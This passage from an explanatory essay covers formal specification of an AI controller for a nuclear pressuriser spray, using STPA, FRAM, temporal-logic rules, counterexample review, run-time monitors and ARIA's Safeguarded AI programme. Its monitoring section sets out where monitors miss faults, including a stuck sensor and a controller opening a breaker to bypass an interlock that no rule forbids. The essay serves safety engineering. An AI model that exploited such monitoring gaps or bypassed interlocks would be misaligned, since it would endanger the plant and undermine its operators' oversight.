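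The spray lowers the pressure by condensing steam, so it cannot do this if the pressuriser is full of water. It also needs a flow of water, which it typically draws from two of the four loops that carry water through the reactor, according to the NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual, Section 3.2, Reactor Coolant System*. Scoops in those pipes face the current, so the pumps help to drive the spray. The written step that caused the trouble switches off two of the four pumps. If those two feed the spray, the step that raises the pressure also weakens the spray.

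Spraying cold water into a hot vessel also stresses the metal, and the American design has a protective sleeve where the spray line meets the pressuriser. In the dialogue Carvalho and colleagues recorded, the departing foreman mentioned a coolant temperature of 69, evidently in degrees Celsius. Steam at 36 bar is at about 244°C, so if the pressuriser held steam at that pressure, the crew sprayed it with water about 175°C colder. Nobody discusses this difference in the published dialogue.

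By contrast, the coolant was in no danger of boiling, because water at 69°C boils only below about 0.3 bar. But a controller might use the same rule earlier in a shutdown, when the water is much hotter. *Natural Circulation/Cooldown*, an American emergency procedure for cooling a reactor without its main pumps, requires operators to keep the hot coolant at least 20°F (11°C) below its boiling point. A rule for the spray could include a similar margin.

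The foreman also described a step that an engineer could easily miss. After switching the pressure control to manual and spraying, the crew would return it to automatic ("later we go back"). A controller that copied only the spraying would leave the automatic pressure control off.

### Whether to change the interlock

The crew's other idea was to open a breaker and bypass the interlock. American plants have had a similar interlock, which closes valves to protect the heat-removal system's low-pressure pipes from the reactor's high pressure. According to the NRC's *Issue 99*, these valve closures had caused 27 recorded losses of heat-removal flow by 1981. A real rise in pressure had caused only two. The other 25 amount to about one per reactor every eight years.

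According to Burns, Gerlowski and Malinchak's *Residual Heat Removal System Auto Closure Interlock Removal Report* (1987), some plants responded by disconnecting the power to the valves during refuelling, which their supplier, Westinghouse, recommended in 1977. Burns and colleagues, who worked for Westinghouse, later examined the effects of removing the automatic closure and adding an alarm at the Diablo Canyon plant. They considered whether a burst in the low-pressure pipes would become more likely, whether the heat-removal system would be available more often, and what would happen in a pressure surge. They found no net increase in risk and advised the plant to make both changes. The NRC eventually recommended that plants remove the automatic closure, but did not require it.

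So a method much like the crew's second idea became official advice, and then a reason to change the design. But most of the American valves had closed because of false signals, lost power or mistakes in testing. In the overnight shutdown, the instruments showed the pressure above the limit, and the interlock worked as intended. The American record does not justify bypassing it in that situation.

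The American case also suggests how much work it takes to find the reason for a rule. NRC staff were concerned that people had misunderstood the basis for the interlock, and estimated that reviewing and documenting that basis would take four person-weeks at each plant. That is manageable for one interlock, but a specification may contain hundreds of rules.

### Tracing links with FRAM

The engineer found the link between the pumps and the spray by reading about one piece of equipment. The functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), which Hollnagel developed, is a more systematic way to look for such links. Analysts use it as follows:

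1. List the functions, meaning the things that people or machines have to do.
2. Describe six aspects of each function.
3. Link the functions wherever the output of one serves as an aspect of another.
4. Ask how each function varies in practice, and follow the effects along the links.
5. Decide which variations to encourage, limit or monitor.

For the function "lower the pressure with the spray", the six aspects might be:

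| Aspect | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts it? | An interlock blocks a cooling circuit. |
| Output | What does it produce? | A lower pressure |
| Precondition | What must already be true? | The pressuriser contains steam. |
| Resource | What does it use? | Water driven by a running pump |
| Control | What guides or limits it? | Pressure limits and the supervisor's approval |
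| Time | What affects its timing? | The end of the shift and the deadline for a cold reactor |

The function "switch off two pumps" has the output "two pumps running". That output is linked to the spray's resource, so the analyst has to ask which two pumps.

Laarni, Tomminen and colleagues (2020), in *Promoting Operational Readiness Through Procedures in Nuclear Domain*, tried FRAM on a procedure of about 20 steps from a Finnish nuclear plant. The procedure covers an emergency in which control rods fail to drop into the reactor and the plant injects boron to stop the reaction. Ten people, mostly procedure writers and simulator trainers, built the model in two meetings. They noticed that two steps did not describe the state the plant should reach, and recommended improvements to the procedure.

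The researchers then analysed videos of 13 crews handling the emergency in a simulator. Only six crews used the procedure written for it. All 13 used a more general one for failed shutdowns, which they knew better and which contained most of the same tasks. This surprised the researchers, but every crew achieved the main goals. Crews took between 30 seconds and more than nine minutes to notice the boron injection. An engineer who assumed that operators notice it within five minutes would have been wrong about at least one crew.

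The videos and the model showed the same main sources of variation, but the model also predicted variation where the videos showed little. Building the model was laborious, and its larger diagrams were hard to read. Laarni and colleagues call their findings quite modest compared with those from other industries. They also had no comparison group, so the same ten people might have noticed the two incomplete steps just by reading the procedure together. Hollnagel (2018), in *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, advises against using the method without knowing the theory behind it, and learning that theory adds to the work.

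### Looking for harmful actions with STPA

FRAM is good at showing what a practice depends on. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which grew out of Leveson's work on accidents, concentrates on how a control action could cause harm. The analyst names the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then draws the control structure: who or what controls the plant, with which commands and what feedback. Next, the analyst asks of each command how it could be unsafe in four ways, and finally looks for causes. For the spray, the third stage might give:

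| How the command could be unsafe | Example | Resulting constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give it. | The circuit stays blocked and the coolant stops cooling. | Spray or call a person. |
| The controller gives it in the wrong state. | Cold water hits a very hot pressuriser. | Limit the temperature difference. |
| The timing or order is wrong. | The controller sprays after stopping the pumps that feed the spray. | Keep a feeding pump running. |
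| It stops too soon or lasts too long. | The block returns, or the pressure falls too far. | Set a pressure at which to stop. |

This is one of the better ways to find missing prohibitions, because the analyst asks about harm even if no operator has ever caused it. But somebody has to know that cold water can damage a hot vessel, or the analyst might leave the second row blank and consider the table complete.

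Dainoff, Murray and colleagues (2022) point out in *Using Systems Theoretic Process Analysis and Causal Analysis* that the control structure lets engineers set broad safety constraints before they build any particular function. They also applied a related accident-analysis method to a reactor shutdown involving a new digital controller. They compared the controller as delivered with the available procedures and considered possible reasons for a missing log entry. Unwritten practice tends to go unnoticed in such places. However, they already knew about the incident and where to look, so the case does not show that STPA would have found the problems beforehand.

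### The revised rule

The engineer can now write a rule. The controller may spray only when the plant is "ready", which means that all these conditions hold:

- The pressure is above 32 bar and no higher than 36 bar.
- At least two independent pressure transmitters agree.
- The pressuriser contains steam.
- A pump that feeds the spray is running.
- The difference in temperature between the spray water and the pressuriser is within the manufacturer's limit.
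- The coolant is at least 11°C below its boiling point.

The lower pressure limit and the ten minutes below are invented, and the plant's engineers would have to replace them. The upper limit is the highest pressure at which the crew is known to have used the spray. The new version no longer assumes that the pressure never exceeds 33 bar and instead requires the controller to check the pressure.

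| | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| W2 | **G** ( circuits = 3 ↔ pressure ≤ 34 ) | As before, all three circuits run exactly when the pressure is at or below 34 bar. |
| W3 | **G** ( spray ∧ ready → **F**≤10 min ( pressure ≤ 34 ∨ ¬spray ) ) | If the controller keeps spraying under these conditions, the pressure falls to 34 bar within ten minutes. |
| S2 | **G** ( spray → ready ) | The controller sprays only when the plant is ready. |
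| S3 | **G** ( circuits < 3 ∧ ready → spray ) | If a circuit is blocked and the plant is ready, it sprays. |
| S4 | **G** ( circuits < 3 ∧ ¬ready → person called ) | If a circuit is blocked and the plant is not ready, it calls a person. |
| S5 | **G** ( ¬breaker open ) | It never bypasses the interlock. |
| S6 | **G** ( ¬spray → automatic pressure control ) | When it is not spraying, the automatic pressure control is on. |
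| R | **G** ( circuits < 3 → **F**≤10 min ( circuits = 3 ∨ person called ) ) | Within ten minutes of a block, all three circuits run or the controller has called a person. |

The symbol ∨ means "or". The proof considers a moment when a circuit is blocked:

1. If the plant is not ready, the controller calls a person (S4), which satisfies R.
2. If the plant is ready, the controller sprays (S3). Within ten minutes, either the pressure falls to 34 bar or the spraying stops (W3).
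3. If the pressure falls to 34 bar, all three circuits run (W2).
4. If the spraying stops, then by S3 either all three circuits are running or the plant is no longer ready. In the second case, the controller calls a person if a circuit is still blocked (S4).

The requirement is weaker than the original, which allowed no interruption. Someone with the authority to do so has to accept that one circuit may stop for up to ten minutes. R also does not specify whether the person answers or knows what to do.

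American plants already have a device that grants permission in this way. During a normal shutdown, operators need to block the signal that would start emergency injection when the pressure falls. According to the NRC manual, they can do so only if at least two of three transmitters read below 1,915 pounds per square inch (about 132 bar). If at least two later read that value or more, the block ends automatically. A permission for the spray should also end automatically, and S2 ensures that it does.

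A change to the procedure could make most of this unnecessary. If the controller lowered the pressure to 30 bar while all four pumps were running, a rise of 3 bar would take it only to 33 bar, which would not trigger the interlock. But nobody has explained the rise, so it may be larger next time. The pumps may also need a minimum pressure. The engineer could adopt the new step after testing it and keep the conditional rule as a backup.

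### Showing operators what the draft allows

Operators are unlikely to find mistakes in a page of formulas, but they can judge an example of how the plant might behave over time. In counterexample review, a program generates such an example from the draft specification, the engineer displays it as a chart or simulator replay, and an operator says whether the behavior is acceptable. If the behavior breaks a written requirement, the operator can help decide whether the controller or the requirement is wrong.

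To find missing rules, the engineer also has to show histories in which the controller obeys every rule. This one satisfies the whole draft:

| Minute | Pressure | Spray | Circuits running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 bar | On | 2 |
| 4 | 34 bar | Off | 3 |
| 6 | 35 bar | On | 2 |
| 8 | 34 bar | Off | 3 |
| 10 | 35 bar | On | 2 |

An operator would probably object at once that the circuit keeps stopping and starting, which is bad for the equipment. The engineer would then add a rule:

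S7: **G** ( spray ∧ **X** ready → **X** spray )

Once the controller starts to spray, it must now keep spraying while the plant is ready, normally until the pressure reaches 32 bar. The proof still holds because S7 only restricts the controller further. A solver would have to check that the rules remain consistent.

A program could generate endless histories, but most would be uninformative, so it is more useful to ask for extremes, such as the longest period of spraying, the largest temperature difference or the most valve movements. Operators may also approve a chart just because it looks plausible. To test for this, engineers could include some histories with known faults. If the operators spot only half of these, their approval of the others is weak evidence that those histories are correct.

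The best evidence for this kind of review comes from the experts' meetings in the Atlantic air traffic project, but the team did not separate what the simulator contributed from what the experts found by reading. None of the nuclear studies described here has a comparable result.

### Simulator trials

A simulator can show whether the revised rule works when the plant does not behave as the engineer expects. The engineer can use the STPA table to choose what to vary: which pumps are running, how hot the pressuriser is, and when the spray starts. The engineer should also simulate a transmitter that reads 3 bar too high, because Carvalho and colleagues could not rule out an instrument error.

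An engineer can learn from giving experienced crews the same faults and comparing their actions with the controller's. If a crew waits where the controller sprays, the engineer can ask why. Watching crews is useful even after experts have discussed a procedure at length. In the Finnish videos, seven crews did not use the procedure, which the researchers had not foreseen.

Before they treat a successful run as evidence, engineers need to check that the simulator can show each kind of damage in the STPA table, including thermal stress in the pressuriser.

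### Monitoring assumptions in operation

Some false assumptions will survive all these checks. A run-time monitor, a program that compares the plant's readings with the written environment assumptions while the controller is working, can catch some of them. If the engineer had kept the original assumption, **G** ( pressure ≤ 33 ), the monitor would have raised an alarm as soon as the pressure passed 33 bar, possibly before the interlock acted at 34.

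A monitor can do this without knowing why the pressure rose or that crews have a remedy. However, it can only detect a conflict between a reading and a formula that somebody has written:

| Event | Written formula that it breaks | Monitor's response |
|---|---|---|
| The pressure rises to 36 bar. | **G** ( pressure ≤ 33 ) | Alarm |
| The pressure rises to 36 bar, but the only transmitter sticks at 33. | **G** ( pressure ≤ 33 ) | None |
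| The controller opens the breaker, and the engineer forgot to forbid this. | None | None |

In the last case, the plant behaves as the model predicts and the controller follows its specification. Even a monitor that also checked the controller's own rules would have nothing to flag at first, because no rule covers the breaker. It might react later if the result broke some other assumption, but by then the harm may have occurred. Engineers therefore have to look for missing prohibitions before deploying the controller, using methods such as STPA and the review of permitted histories.

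Monitoring can also detect a false assumption too late. W3 is the assumption that the spray works within ten minutes, so the monitor may need the full ten minutes to detect that it doesn't. An earlier warning would require another formula, for example that the pressure falls by at least half a bar in the first two minutes.

Zheng and colleagues propose that when a monitor detects a problem, a simpler controller that engineers have verified should take over from the AI. They also want each component to have written assumptions about sensor quality, delays and the like, and to report "unknown" when these fail. This would help with the stuck transmitter if a second instrument disagreed with it. But if engineers derive the backup controller from the same manuals, it may lack the same operator practices. Stopping is not always safe either, because a reactor still needs cooling after shutdown.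 Zheng and colleagues offer a research agenda and do not test the arrangement on a plant.

Each alarm is also a chance to recover more unwritten knowledge. An engineer can show the operators the record and ask whether they have seen this before and what they did. Asked about the overnight shutdown, the operators would have mentioned the spray.

### ARIA's programme

Most of the steps above still take a lot of expert time. ARIA's programme aims to reduce that time with AI tools that help people write and check formal models. In the thesis *Safeguarded AI*, published in May 2026, Ammann argues that as AI agents produce more proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". People will therefore need to examine the specifications and assumptions especially carefully.

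Ammann, who directs the programme, lists several kinds of tool that would help. One kind would draw out requirements and assumptions, including tacit knowledge and knowledge divided among several people. Another would show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. The plan also includes run-time monitoring and, for some physical systems, a backup controller. It therefore covers much of the process that the spray rule went through, but these are goals, and the thesis does not test how well such tools recover what operators know.

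Since 2024, ARIA has shifted £18 million that it had set aside for training AI models into developing mathematical tools. The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity, where the whole system may consist of software. Later applications may include industrial process control and energy systems, but the programme is due to end in late 2027, so plant operators may have to wait some time for tools designed around their problems.

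HASH, a software company, leads the work on how people and AI write and review specifications together. *Safeguarded AI*, a company announcement of 18 May 2026 by HASH's chief executive (Vilkinsons, 2026), describes projects with firms in chemical and biopharmaceutical manufacturing and supply chains, but gives no results from them. HASH is also developing Brunch, a tool for writing, eliciting and auditing formal models, and Petrinaut, an editor for diagrams of processes that run at the same time.

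To test such a tool, researchers could have two teams specify the same process unit, one with the tool and one without. Before the teams started, the researchers would observe the operators and list the practices that the manuals omit. They could then count how many of these practices each team recovered and how many false rules it added.

### AI advice in grid control rooms

Electricity grid control rooms are another place to collect operators' knowledge, because some already use AI for advice. TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and much of Germany, has a tool called GridOptions. It predicts, up to 24 hours ahead, where power lines may become overloaded and recommends ways to prevent this. Operators see evidence for and against several options and decide themselves.

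Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos explain in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (2026) that information in GridOptions flows only from the AI to the operator, so an operator who rejects a recommendation cannot tell the tool why. Two of the researchers work for TenneT, either solely or alongside a post at Delft University of Technology, so they know the tool well but are not independent of it.

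The researchers held two sessions in the control room in which operators thought aloud. Operators' decisions depended strongly on how much time they had and how uncertain the forecast was. The researchers then designed a version in which operators could set constraints. For example, an operator who likes one substation's configuration could fix it and ask the AI to optimise the rest. In an emergency, the operator could restrict the search to one region and to solutions the AI can calculate in under five minutes.

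Some of these constraints could reflect what a model of the grid leaves out. Operators arrange switching by telephone and, as Koster et al. note, can coordinate with only a limited number of colleagues at once. A plan with a dozen simultaneous switching actions might be electrically correct but impossible to carry out. An operator who asked for a simpler plan would be supplying a missing requirement.

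In the proposed design, the AI uses such a constraint in its next calculation. Koster and colleagues do not describe using operators' corrections to train the AI or to revise a permanent specification. TenneT could use them to revise a specification by recording each constraint with a short reason and looking for ones that operators add repeatedly. If operators often exclude the same configuration, an engineer should find out whether it is dangerous, awkward to set up or merely unfamiliar.

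A frequent correction can still be dangerous, as the overfilling at Texas City was, so it should go through the same steps as the spray: finding the reason for it, looking for harm, writing down the conditions, and testing the result.
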